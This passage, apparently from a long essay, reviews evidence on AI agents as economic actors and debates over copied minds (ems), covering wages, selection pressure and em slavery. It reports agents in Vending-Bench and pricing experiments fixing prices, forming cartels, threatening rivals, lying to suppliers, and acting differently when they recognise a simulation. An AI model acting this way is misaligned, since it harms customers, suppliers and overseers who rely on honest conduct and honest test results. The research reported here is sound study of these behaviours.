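| Two GPT-5.2 agents, average of last 50 rounds | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.75 |

Pairs of GPT-4 agents also kept prices above the equilibrium under both main prompts, which told them to maximise long-run profit. With the first, which also included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, total profits came close to the monopoly level. With the second, which added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales, prices averaged about 1.69.

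The high prices were partly due to plans to avoid retaliation. The models wrote themselves plans between rounds. Fish and colleagues rewound runs, replaced the plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and recorded the price the model then chose. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038.

A rational agent that cares less about the future should fear retaliation less and cut its prices sooner. To test this, Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that profit now is always better than profit later. The average price barely changed, at 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it, and the models wrote about price wars more often.

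This is a simple market with two sellers, and every agent was told to make money. High prices are also compatible with self-interest, since a patient profit-seeker would want them. But they weaken one step in Hanson's forecast, because pay falls to running cost only if the sellers of copied labour undercut one another. Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which model-run firms with lasting memories did this across several products without communicating.

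### Cartels and broken promises

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, built *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The company scores the model on its final bank balance and tells it in the prompt to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

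In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that that model, released in May, fixed prices less often than its predecessors, but raised its main drinks prices by about 34 percent after one agreement and threatened price wars against agents that broke agreements. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the next model, Fable 5, was the only one to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in ten.

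Cartels cannot enforce their agreements in court, and in July a cartel of AI agents failed at once. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account, in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

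In four Arena games that September, none of the three contestants colluded, but all deceived suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games. Four games with a new line-up can't show whether newer models collude less in general.

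Another weakness of simulations is that the models often recognise them. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because its customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Its successor, Fable 5.2, had read the paper describing the test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and came twelfth. Believing that nobody was real made Fable 5 readier to cheat and Fable 5.2 more timid, so neither result reliably predicts how they would treat real customers.

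Tests with real money avoid this problem, but there have been few. In 2025 Anthropic's *Project Vend* had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit, but it did not succeed. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and run them. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal 2026) describes the first results, from late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all fifteen lost money. Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Few new businesses recover their costs in 77 hours, so ranking by profit over that time mostly rewards spending little.

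### Copies of the same model

In an economy of copied minds, the two sides of a deal may well run on the same model. Little research has tested whether copies would cooperate more with each other than with strangers.

Both firms in the pricing experiment ran on the same model and kept prices high, but neither knew what it was competing against, so they can't have been favouring a copy of the same model. Having the same instructions did matter. When one agent's prompt mentioned undercutting and the other's was more cautious, the undercutting agent charged less and earned more. The cautious agent also set lower prices than it did against another cautious agent. Agents that reason alike can apparently keep prices high without favouring each other.

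Agents weren't always kind to copies of themselves either. Masumori and Ikegami list their two-agent results by model, so GPT-4o's victims were probably other copies of GPT-4o. The July Arena couldn't test whether agents favoured their own model. TechFeed explains that the agents knew their rivals were AIs, but that human pseudonyms hid which models they were.

*Project Deal* reports that an employee let her Claude agent buy itself a present, and it offered $3 for nineteen ping-pong balls. The seller's agent, also Claude, wrote that a sale to "a fellow Claude" felt "cosmically correct". This is one anecdote, and a proper test would keep skill and instructions the same and change only whether an agent knows it is dealing with its own copy.

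### Instructions, training or a lasting aim

Instructions explain much of the competitive behaviour. Nearly all the agents that fixed or defended prices had been told to make money, and small changes in wording affected the results. Fish and colleagues also found that wording mattered in auctions where two bidders value an item equally and the winner pays its own bid. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 percent for agents reminded that higher bids win more often.

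Instructions can't explain why models given the same task behave differently. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7 lied about refunds and tried to control competitors' supplies. It found no such conduct in Opus 4.8 but found similar conduct in Fable 5. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude, citing integrity. Claude 2.1, which is older still, ended two of its three runs for Fish and colleagues by refusing to set prices at all, even with no competitor in the market. Differences in training are the most likely cause, though differences in ability may also contribute.

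Andon Labs suspects that training rewards such conduct and that the models then find excuses for it. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". But the company compared finished models. To test whether the suspected rewards cause the conduct, a developer would have to train the same model with and without them.

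There is less evidence that the models have a lasting aim. GPT-4o's choices in the study by Mazeika and colleagues implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and it was also the most aggressive model in the Sugarscape world. These results hint at a lasting aim, but most of the aggression disappeared when the prompt mentioned a game. The vending models also don't seem to care only about money. Fable 5 was willing to lie and collude, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that it avoids whatever is easiest to detect, which would be less reassuring than if it refused on moral grounds.

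### How much of *Homo economicus* survives

The best-supported finding is that large models rank hypothetical outcomes with few contradictions, although their choices over time and their open-ended answers fit the theory less well. The pricing experiments show that they can also pursue profit over hundreds of decisions and anticipate how a rival will respond.

The evidence contradicts the assumption that agents make no mistakes. In one run, Opus 4.8 sent over $9,000 to a supplier for a "membership", and a *Project Deal* agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Some of the models also broke agreements or cheated suppliers, so the evidence doesn't support taking enforcement for granted.

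Selfishness is the hardest assumption to judge, because in most of these experiments the profit motive came from the prompt. Hanson's economics of copying doesn't require a selfish model if the model's owner wants money and the model follows orders competently. But a model might cheat on the owner's behalf, or be too timid or gullible to make a profit.

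## Copying and the fall of wages to running cost

Hanson's case for very low wages begins with an example from his 1994 essay, a contract lawyer who has been uploaded. He supposed that she doesn't mind whether more lawyers like her exist, and that somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy would start with little besides her skills.

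Lawyers' pay falls all the way to running cost only if a copy of an uploaded lawyer is a good substitute for other lawyers, somebody finances the copying, at least a few uploaded lawyers agree to be copied at low pay, and nobody stops them.

### From one copy to most of a profession

Copies substitute best where clients want standard work. Hanson thought a large group of identical lawyers might even have an advantage, because they could build a reputation together. He expected copies to do worse in creative trades, where thinking alike is a handicap. He also thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers', since early uploads would lack good bodies. Even a trade that no upload has learned is not safe, because a lender can finance a copy to learn it if the trade pays enough to cover the cost of learning.

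The copy has no savings, so it has to borrow money to buy its hardware. Suppose lawyers earn $100,000 a year and a copy costs $10,000 a year to run, including repayments on the hardware. The copy then has $90,000 a year left over, and lenders will compete to lend to it. Hanson suggested that lenders could discourage default by refusing to lend to any upload if another copy from the same family had deliberately failed to repay.

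The third premise can hold even if most uploads refuse to be copied for low pay. Suppose nearly all of a thousand uploaded lawyers refuse to be copied for less than $60,000 a year, but a handful accept $12,000. Those few can fill every vacancy with copies of themselves, so the others can't keep pay up by refusing. Pay falls to about $12,000, and soon most contract lawyers are copies of a few people. Hanson specified that there must be enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep their wages high.

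Pay might stop falling before it reached running cost if no capable upload thought it worthwhile to make copies that earned so little. Hanson doubted that this limit would last, since the lineages that accepted low pay would multiply fastest. Without the limit, pay falls until any further cut in a copy's living standard would reduce its output so much that it could not earn enough to cover even the lower standard.

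### Low pay and great wealth

Suppose there are 1,000 human lawyers at $100,000 each, copies do identical work for $10,000, and hardware is available at a constant price. What happens next depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the amount of work clients buy responds to its price. At a constant elasticity, the number of lawyers at work is

1,000 × (100,000 / pay) ^ elasticity

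| Elasticity | Lawyers at work when pay is $10,000 | Total pay per year | Clients' gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3,200 | $32 million | $137 million |
| 1 | 10,000 | $100 million | $230 million |
| 2 | 100,000 | $1 billion | $900 million |

With an elasticity of 1, the workforce grows tenfold and total pay doesn't change. With an elasticity of 2, the workforce grows a hundredfold and total pay tenfold, although each lawyer still earns a tenth of the old salary. In every row, clients save $90 million on the work they were already buying and buy extra work that is worth more to them than it costs. The human lawyers lose at most $90 million between them, because each could still earn $10,000. So the clients gain more than the lawyers lose, but nothing in the market makes the clients share that gain with the lawyers.

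The copies spend almost all their pay on chips, electricity, cooling, space and loan repayments. If manufacturers can easily make more hardware, most of the money covers the cost of making it. If they can't, demand from copies drives up the price of existing hardware, and pay and running cost meet somewhere above $10,000. The amount above $10,000 then goes to the owners of the chips, the power stations and the land under them. The original lawyer also receives a share if she can charge for permission to copy her.

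Hanson argued that most people could stop working and still get richer if they held a typical mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the idea on Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." Julian Simon was an economist who thought that growing populations make people richer. In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan objected to Hanson's description of humans in this future as marginalised, arguing that nobody would use that word for a group that owned 90 percent of the world's financial assets.

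Both arguments are about humans as a group. A person who owns nothing and lives by working loses that income and gains only from cheaper goods, and some goods may become more expensive. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that land rents would rise enormously, and humans need much more room than copies do. Even people who own a lot are safe only if the law keeps protecting their property.

### Bans, taxes and hidden copies

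Governments might forbid copying. Hanson expected that a ban in one country would move the work to another unless governments acted together. Even under a world government, he thought some people might copy uploads in secret. He also thought delay would increase inequality, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first uploads could run faster and copy themselves more widely before rivals appeared.

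Hanson preferred a tax on copies, with the proceeds going to those who lose their wages. For the lawyers, a tax of $5,000 a year on each copy raises the price of a lawyer to $15,000. With an elasticity of 2, clients hire about 44,000 copies and the tax brings in $222 million, far more than the human lawyers have lost. With an elasticity of 1, it brings in only $33 million, too little to compensate them. Hanson noted that if each copy is counted as a person, such a tax transfers money from the poor to the relatively rich.

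James Hughes, a bioethicist, called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a 2004 book. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), the two argued about how far the law could change that scenario. Hughes wanted redistribution, limits on copying, a maximum working week of 50 hours and a rule that uploads spend at least 30 percent of their processing time on themselves. Hanson replied that he had modelled a lightly regulated economy because economists usually start there, and that he didn't oppose regulation.

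Hanson and Hughes agreed that rules which raised wages a lot would mean far fewer uploads. Hughes compared this to compulsory schooling, which gave parents less reason to have children for their labour. He saw nothing wrong with having fewer uploads, because he thinks people who don't yet exist have no rights. Hanson saw it as a loss, since he thinks it good to create lives worth living. He also pressed Hughes to say which poor he wanted to help, since a lineage of a million copies could be very rich as a family while each member was poor.

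Hanson's practical objection was that employers would cheat. Suppose an upload costs $1 a year to run and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. John Smith, an upload, wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year. If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself instead, he pays $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies are unlikely to report him. To stop him, a government might have to inspect every computer that could run uploads efficiently, and it would also have to make sure that no other country allowed a lower wage.

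Hughes answered that technology would make enforcement cheaper too, as it has with speeding fines. Both accepted that the rules would have to be global. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise upload wages above ten times their unregulated level. That limit is a guess, and it would still allow regulation to restore the contract lawyer's old salary, which was ten times her running cost.

### Owners who limit the number of copies

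Pay can also stay high if one owner controls the supply of a skill. If only one template (a stored mind from which copies are made) can do a certain job, its owner will make however many copies earn the most profit.

With an elasticity of 2, the owner makes the most profit by charging twice the running cost, or $20,000 a year. Clients then hire 25,000 copies and the owner makes $250 million. Under competition, clients would hire 100,000 copies and owners would make no profit. With an elasticity of 1, clients spend $100 million in total whatever the price, so the owner makes the most profit by supplying as little work as possible. The owner charges just under the $100,000 that human lawyers charge and makes about $90 million.

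A second template of equal quality ends this pricing power, unless the two owners avoid undercutting each other, as the pairs of language models did in the pricing experiments. A slightly worse template also limits the price. If copies of the second-best lawyer sell for $10,000 and copies of the best do 20 percent more work, clients will pay at most $12,000 for a copy of the best.

The owner must also control the copies. Hanson wrote in 1994 that some families might decide centrally how many copies to make and not let individual copies make more. A commenter on his blog, Overcoming Bias, doubted that contracts within a family could prevent undercutting, because no contract enforces itself and a copy facing deletion would gladly work for a cent less. Hanson also warned that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves. Those copies would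 also compete with the legal ones. He imagined uploads preferring physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anybody broke in.

### The labour market of *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) later estimated how much competition his argument requires. He expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly four times the cost of hardware and utilities once uploads of about 1,000 people are competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds.

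Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of the book of the same name, raises the question of whether wages near subsistence would be 1 percent above it or 50 percent. An em earning 50 percent above subsistence could spend a third of its pay as it liked, while one earning 1 percent above could afford hardly anything but its own hardware.

Differences in pay between occupations would mostly disappear. A brilliant lawyer costs no more to run than a mediocre one, and copying makes her just as plentiful, so only training costs would still affect wages. In a passage from the book that Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson concludes that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than people do. He expects the 1,000 most productive lineages, which he calls clans, to earn most of the wages.

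Most ems would work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. Short-lived copies would do most of the work because they cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever they learn is lost when they end. An em can also lower its subsistence cost by running more slowly. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes an em that costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has saved $10. At a thousandth of that speed it costs 10 cents a year, which equals the interest on its savings at 1 percent, so it can retire indefinitely, although it will experience only one week every twenty years.

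Slavery would be possible in this economy, but Hanson thinks it would bring little profit. An owner saves only the difference between an em's wage and its running cost, and competition has already made that difference small.

### Wages when a company owns the mind

Competition between companies that own AI models can push down the price of the models' work, just as competition between uploads would push down uploads' pay. This doesn't require the models to accept low pay or take out loans, because the companies own them. Human workers who do the same job have to match the lower price.

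Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out what this does to human wages. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In the simplest case, where growth depends on all kinds of work and all workers have the same skill, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + c × H)

where Q is the amount of computing power, H the number of workers, c the computing power needed to replace one worker and A the output from one more unit of computing power. A worker's marginal product, and so the wage, is A × c. Nobody would pay more, because an employer could buy the computing power instead.

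Suppose replacing a worker takes 10 units of computing power and each unit produces $2,000 a year. The wage is then $20,000 a year. If there are 1,000 workers and 90,000 units of computing power, workers receive 10 percent of all income. When computing power grows to 990,000 units, their share falls to 1 percent, but the wage is still $20,000. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income approaches zero in this way, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

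*The Age of Em* appears to contradict Restrepo, since Hanson expects wages to take a growing share of world income. They differ partly because Hanson counts an em's pay as wages, even though the em spends most of it on hardware, while Restrepo would count the same money as income from computing power.

Restrepo also finds that total human wages can't fall below their level before AI. If they did, some workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and add more to output than the economy lost when they left. An efficient economy would already have made any such move, so total wages must be at least as high as before. Individual workers' wages can still fall. If computing power is scarce, wages adjust gradually as AI takes over one task after another. If automation instead depends on better software, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when a program becomes able to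 do the last task that only people with her skills could do.

People might keep some jobs, and Restrepo suggests hospitality and live performance, which don't need to expand for the economy to grow. He finds that the cap still limits pay in these jobs, because employers would automate them if pay rose high enough. This depends on his assumption that enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch. The cap doesn't apply if the law requires a human judge, or if an audience will only pay to hear a human sing. Pay in those jobs would then depend on how many displaced workers wanted them.

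### When land and energy are scarce

The zone without AI needs farmland and power, and it has to bid for them against everyone else. Restrepo acknowledges that his guarantee about wages fails if other resources are limited. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, builds its forecast on that possibility. His production function is

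Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

where A is now the level of technology, L is labour, including AI workers, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. Investment can increase labour and capital but not land. If both grow equally while land and technology stay the same, the wage changes in proportion to L to the power of −c.

How much this matters depends on c. If c is 0.1, multiplying labour and capital by 100 cuts wages by about 37 percent, and multiplying them by a million cuts wages by about 75 percent. Technology that made the economy four times as productive would cancel even the larger cut. Barnett therefore thinks wages could well rise for many years after AI can do every job. He expects them to fall later, because productivity can't grow forever. Even at 1 percent a year, productivity would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years. Wages could also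 fall early on if AI workers multiplied much faster than factories and roads.

In a Malthusian economy without AI, wages have a floor at subsistence, because the population shrinks when pay falls below it. AI workers remove that floor because they can keep working for less than a person needs to eat. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties gain when each specialises in what it gives up least to produce, even if one of them is better at everything. Humans could therefore still find something to sell, but they might not earn enough to live on.

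Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. These personal guesses already allow for regulation and for customers who prefer to hire humans. Restrepo adds that if land is scarce, landowners gain more than workers lose. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) also expect most people to live better on investments and other income while wages collapse. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

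### The price of AI work in 2026

Developers usually charge for AI work by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The price of a given level of ability has fallen fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that token prices fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year for the same benchmark score. It cites another that the cost of solving problems falls by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2 on a harder one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also concludes that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls rapidly.

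Customers' bills have risen anyway. According to Bain's *How Token Economics Will Change Opex*, the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number used grew by a factor of 4.5, so total spending rose by a factor of 2.25. If nothing else had changed, that would imply an elasticity of about 2.2, close to the case in which total pay grows even as each copy's pay collapses. But models also became more capable and took on longer tasks, so some of the growth would have happened without the fall in price.

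Heavy users of AI can spend more on computing than on employees. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an Nvidia vice president told Axios his team's computing costs were "far beyond" the cost of its employees. It also reports that Uber's engineers had used up the company's AI budget for the year by April. These examples don't show that AI costs more than people for the same work, because a team may be buying far more work than its employees could do. A research team like the one at Nvidia probably also needs computing power for its experiments.

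An AI worker also has no fixed running cost like the lawyer's $10,000. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) explains that before each new step, an agent rereads its instructions and everything it has done so far, so long tasks become expensive. Agents are also bad at predicting how many tokens they will use. A seller who charges by the job has to guess the cost in advance, and will probably add a margin in case the guess is too low.

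Forecasts for the next few years are much milder than the long-run theory. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. In that case, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would. The contract lawyer's pay fell 90 percent because her copies could do everything she did and clients had no reason to prefer her. But as long as AI does only part of a job, employers still need people for the rest, and cheaper AI can make those people more valuable.

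## Which minds competition selects

When a copy's pay barely covers its running cost, the small surplus determines how many more copies its lineage can buy. Lineages that spend this surplus on copying grow faster than those that spend it on music. After enough rounds of copying, nearly every mind belongs to a lineage that spends on copying, even if no individual has changed its character.

### How one lineage overtakes another

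Selection requires that lineages differ in some trait, that the trait affects how many copies they make, and that the copies inherit it. Uploads meet the last requirement unusually well. Hanson noted in 1994 that children often reject their parents' values, but a copied upload starts out with all the values of its original. He thought differences would keep arising anyway, because a copy in a family of a million would try hard to be unlike the rest.

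Suppose two lineages of 100 copies each do the same work for the same pay. In the time the economy takes to double, each lineage saves enough to buy 110 more copies. The frugal lineage buys all 110 and grows to 210. The musical lineage buys 100, spends the rest on concerts and grows to 200. Their growth factors are 2.1 and 2.0. The odds of one against the other, meaning the number of frugal copies divided by the number of musical copies, grow by the ratio of these factors with every doubling:

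odds after n doublings = starting odds × (2.1 / 2.0)ⁿ

If frugal copies start as 1 percent of the population, they are outnumbered 99 to 1. They reach half the population when 1.05ⁿ reaches 99, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 doublings. Another 94 doublings bring them to 99 percent. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson expects, the first 94 doublings would take less than eight years. At today's rate of about 15 years per doubling, they would take about 1,400 years. With an advantage of 1 percent instead of 5, the frugal copies would need about 460 doublings to reach half the population.

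Human values have escaped this kind of pressure for a while because human generations are slow. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, says that people are in an evolutionary disequilibrium. For example, a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly any man does. Some groups do grow quickly, such as the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control and averaged nine children per family for a century. But each child takes more than a decade to grow up, and society changes in the meantime. Uploads have no such delay, so Bostrom thinks their population could double within days.

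### Hard workers who don't mind short lives

Hanson expected lenders to speed up the selection of uploads willing to work for little. Lenders want to be repaid, so they would look for capable people who will put up with a great deal, rather than wait for less suitable ones to go broke. He thought somebody might also try drugs or torture on copies, restarting from the same saved state until something worked. He didn't recommend this, and suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

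The surviving uploads would probably think differently about death. Suppose a job pays very well if it succeeds, but most copies who try it will fail, run out of money and lose their hardware. An upload who regards losing her hardware this way as dying will refuse the job. Another may take it because she regards the loss as no worse than forgetting a party because she was drunk, and her lineage will collect the occasional large payment. A strong wish for children would be a handicap, since raising a new mind costs much more than copying an adult.

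Hanson expected competition to favor uploads who copy themselves only when the copies earn enough to justify their cost, so he didn't expect uploads to become as poor or as numerous as possible. An upload who makes copies because she enjoys their company will have a large family for a time, but many of its members will earn too little, and more selective lineages will eventually overtake hers. Leisure can survive if it makes workers more productive later, but Hanson expected uploads to give up "frills", his term for spending that doesn't contribute enough to long-term productivity. How human the survivors would be therefore depends on how much of human life is useful for work.

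### Obedient copies

Caplan accepted that employers would select which people to copy, but thought Hanson had picked the wrong traits. *The Age of Em* assumes that ems behave much as people do, but also that employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have little personal life and never complain.

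Caplan (2016) argued that most people won't see ems as human, and neither will the law. Humans will at first decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in, so slavery will be an option. In his view, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know what each worker can do. An owner who sets the quota too high ends up punishing people who did their best. With ems, an owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieve, and hold every later copy to that standard. He expected the arrangement to last because ems bred for docility wouldn't rebel.

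In another post that month, Caplan (2016) added that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them. Since he doubts that ems would be conscious, he considers this a great outcome, with humans rich and safe.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that people have varied a lot in how hard they work and how submissive they are, while remaining recognisably human. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850. He also argued that threats of pain help only with routine physical work. Caplan (2016) objected that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. This is a single case, and nobody knows how quickly they would have worked without the threat.

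Hanson then reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*. He reports that slaves made up about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South, and make up about 0.3 percent of the world population today. Owners relied on pain and close control in mines, in galleys and on plantations. Where the work called for judgement or care, they more often let slaves keep some of their earnings, and some slaves eventually bought their freedom. He found no data on docility among slaves, but in personality research docility is associated mainly with neuroticism, which lowers productivity, and to some extent with agreeableness, which raises it in most jobs.

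Hanson also conceded that if the law allowed slavery, a single productive enslaved em could be copied enough times to staff a whole slave sector, so a shortage of willing or captured people wouldn't prevent one from forming. The outcome would depend on which arrangement is most productive for each kind of job.

Ems' speed makes them harder for human owners to control closely. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that an owner who checks on typical ems once a day leaves them alone for three or four years of their own time. He compared this to the longest sea voyages of past centuries. An em overseer could check more often, but the owner would then have to trust the overseer.

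The dispute affects most of Hanson's book. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson quotes Caplan's estimate that at least 90 percent of the book's details are wrong if employers copy docile people and enslave them. Caplan then checked five random pages and judged 80 percent of their content wrong. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson counted only 63 percent from Caplan's own list and attributed half of that to Caplan taking "robot-like" very literally.

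Hanson has the better evidence about complex work done by people. Caplan's point about who chooses is harder to answer, and it applies more strongly to AI models. Hanson could reply that the first people scanned would be successful volunteers who expected decent treatment. But an AI model has no such bargaining position, because its developer shapes its character before it does any work.

### Play, leisure and consciousness

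Bostrom worries that much of human life may give no competitive advantage. He describes two bad futures. In one, uploads rent specialised modules to do more and more of their thinking, including arithmetic, conversation and eventually their personal decisions. More efficient rivals outcompete uploads who prefer to do their own thinking. The result may be a rich and complicated society in which nobody is conscious. In the other future, minds remain conscious, but the fittest do nothing except dull, repetitive work.

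He aims to show that past progress gives no strong reason to trust where evolution will go next, and doesn't claim that either future is likely. He grants that a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind might be the most efficient unit, for example because a mathematics module works well only with a language module made to fit it.

Play might survive as a signal, though Bostrom gives reasons to doubt it. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to grow and carry it, and dancing or joking may similarly show qualities that others can't observe directly. But uploads don't need to attract mates to reproduce, and an auditor who can inspect a mind directly provides easier proof of its qualities, much as lenders look at bank statements rather than an applicant's watch. Some displays of this kind, such as gang violence, also aren't worth preserving.

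Bostrom would call the result a disaster even if minds that play survived. The musical lineage in the example above doubles every time the economy does, even as its share of the population approaches zero. He would still count this as an enormous loss, because other minds would be using resources that could have supported lives worth living.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, doubts that ems would stay human, since employers could alter them as well as choose among them. Stimulants such as Adderall help people concentrate but can damage their health. An em has no body to harm, and an employer could test thousands of adjustments on copies and reload any copy that went wrong. If the employer also controlled the part of the em's brain that produces pleasure, the em might only ever want to think about its task.

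Alexander sees little difference between such a world and an "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. In his example, a battery company replaces its workers, inventor and chief executive with software. Banks run by algorithms replace its shareholders, and its new customers are companies whose trucks carry raw materials to other companies. The economy keeps growing, but nobody benefits.

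In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that much of what Alexander expects employers to remove is useful. Breaks raise productivity even in well-motivated workers. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities, and people who focus only on their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. He added that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job, is just the sort of person an em economy would copy.

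These are facts about unmodified human brains, and an engineer might find a way to eliminate the breaks, so Hanson limits his claim to the early em era. A commenter on his post argued that people would have an incentive to keep looking, because an em altered to do the same work with 10 percent less computing power could take over a whole industry, and whoever found the alteration could charge a licence fee on every copy.

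### Competing for unclaimed stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models selection without employers, among colonists spreading between stars. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", small craft that try to found colonies further out. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, that colonies make their own decisions, and that nobody can enforce ownership of an unclaimed star, so the first seed to arrive gets it.

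Suppose each colony at the frontier launches 1,000 seeds, and at their usual speed one in 500 survives the journey, so each colony leaves two successors. If some colonies sent their seeds a little faster, they would lose more of them but could still leave more than one successor each. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. Speeds keep rising until the fastest sustainable strategy leaves exactly one survivor for every 1,000 seeds. Colonies at the front then still grow as fast as before at each star, but losses between the stars cancel all of that growth.

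In Hanson's model, colonists at the frontier would care little about anything that did not help a seed arrive. Under its assumptions, a thousand very sturdy seeds can be worth as much as a trillion plain ones. Colonists who wanted to spend resources on art or comfort would fall behind, and few would stay long at the stars they had settled.

On his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Carl Shulman asked how much of an advantage such single-mindedness gives. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives, while the "Locusts" only want to expand as fast as possible. The Locusts' advantage depends on how much creating good lives slows colonisation. If the Eudaimonians could expand first and create happy lives later, they might give up very little.

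### Who selects AI models

AI models have no savings to spend on copying themselves. Training favours the outputs that score best, developers decide which version to release, and customers' spending determines how many copies run. Models also pass on their traits less faithfully than uploads do, because developers can retrain them. This resembles Caplan's scenario, in which owners choose and shape their workers, more than Hanson's, in which uploads borrow money to copy themselves.

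El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how selection by an audience changes language models. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story, and GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people who each read both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model further on the message the majority preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

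They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o compared each message with the facts the model had received and flagged problems. These are the results for the models that also learned from comments:

| Task and problem | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
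| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Problems increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama's false social media posts, which became less common. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although silicone did not appear in the product description.

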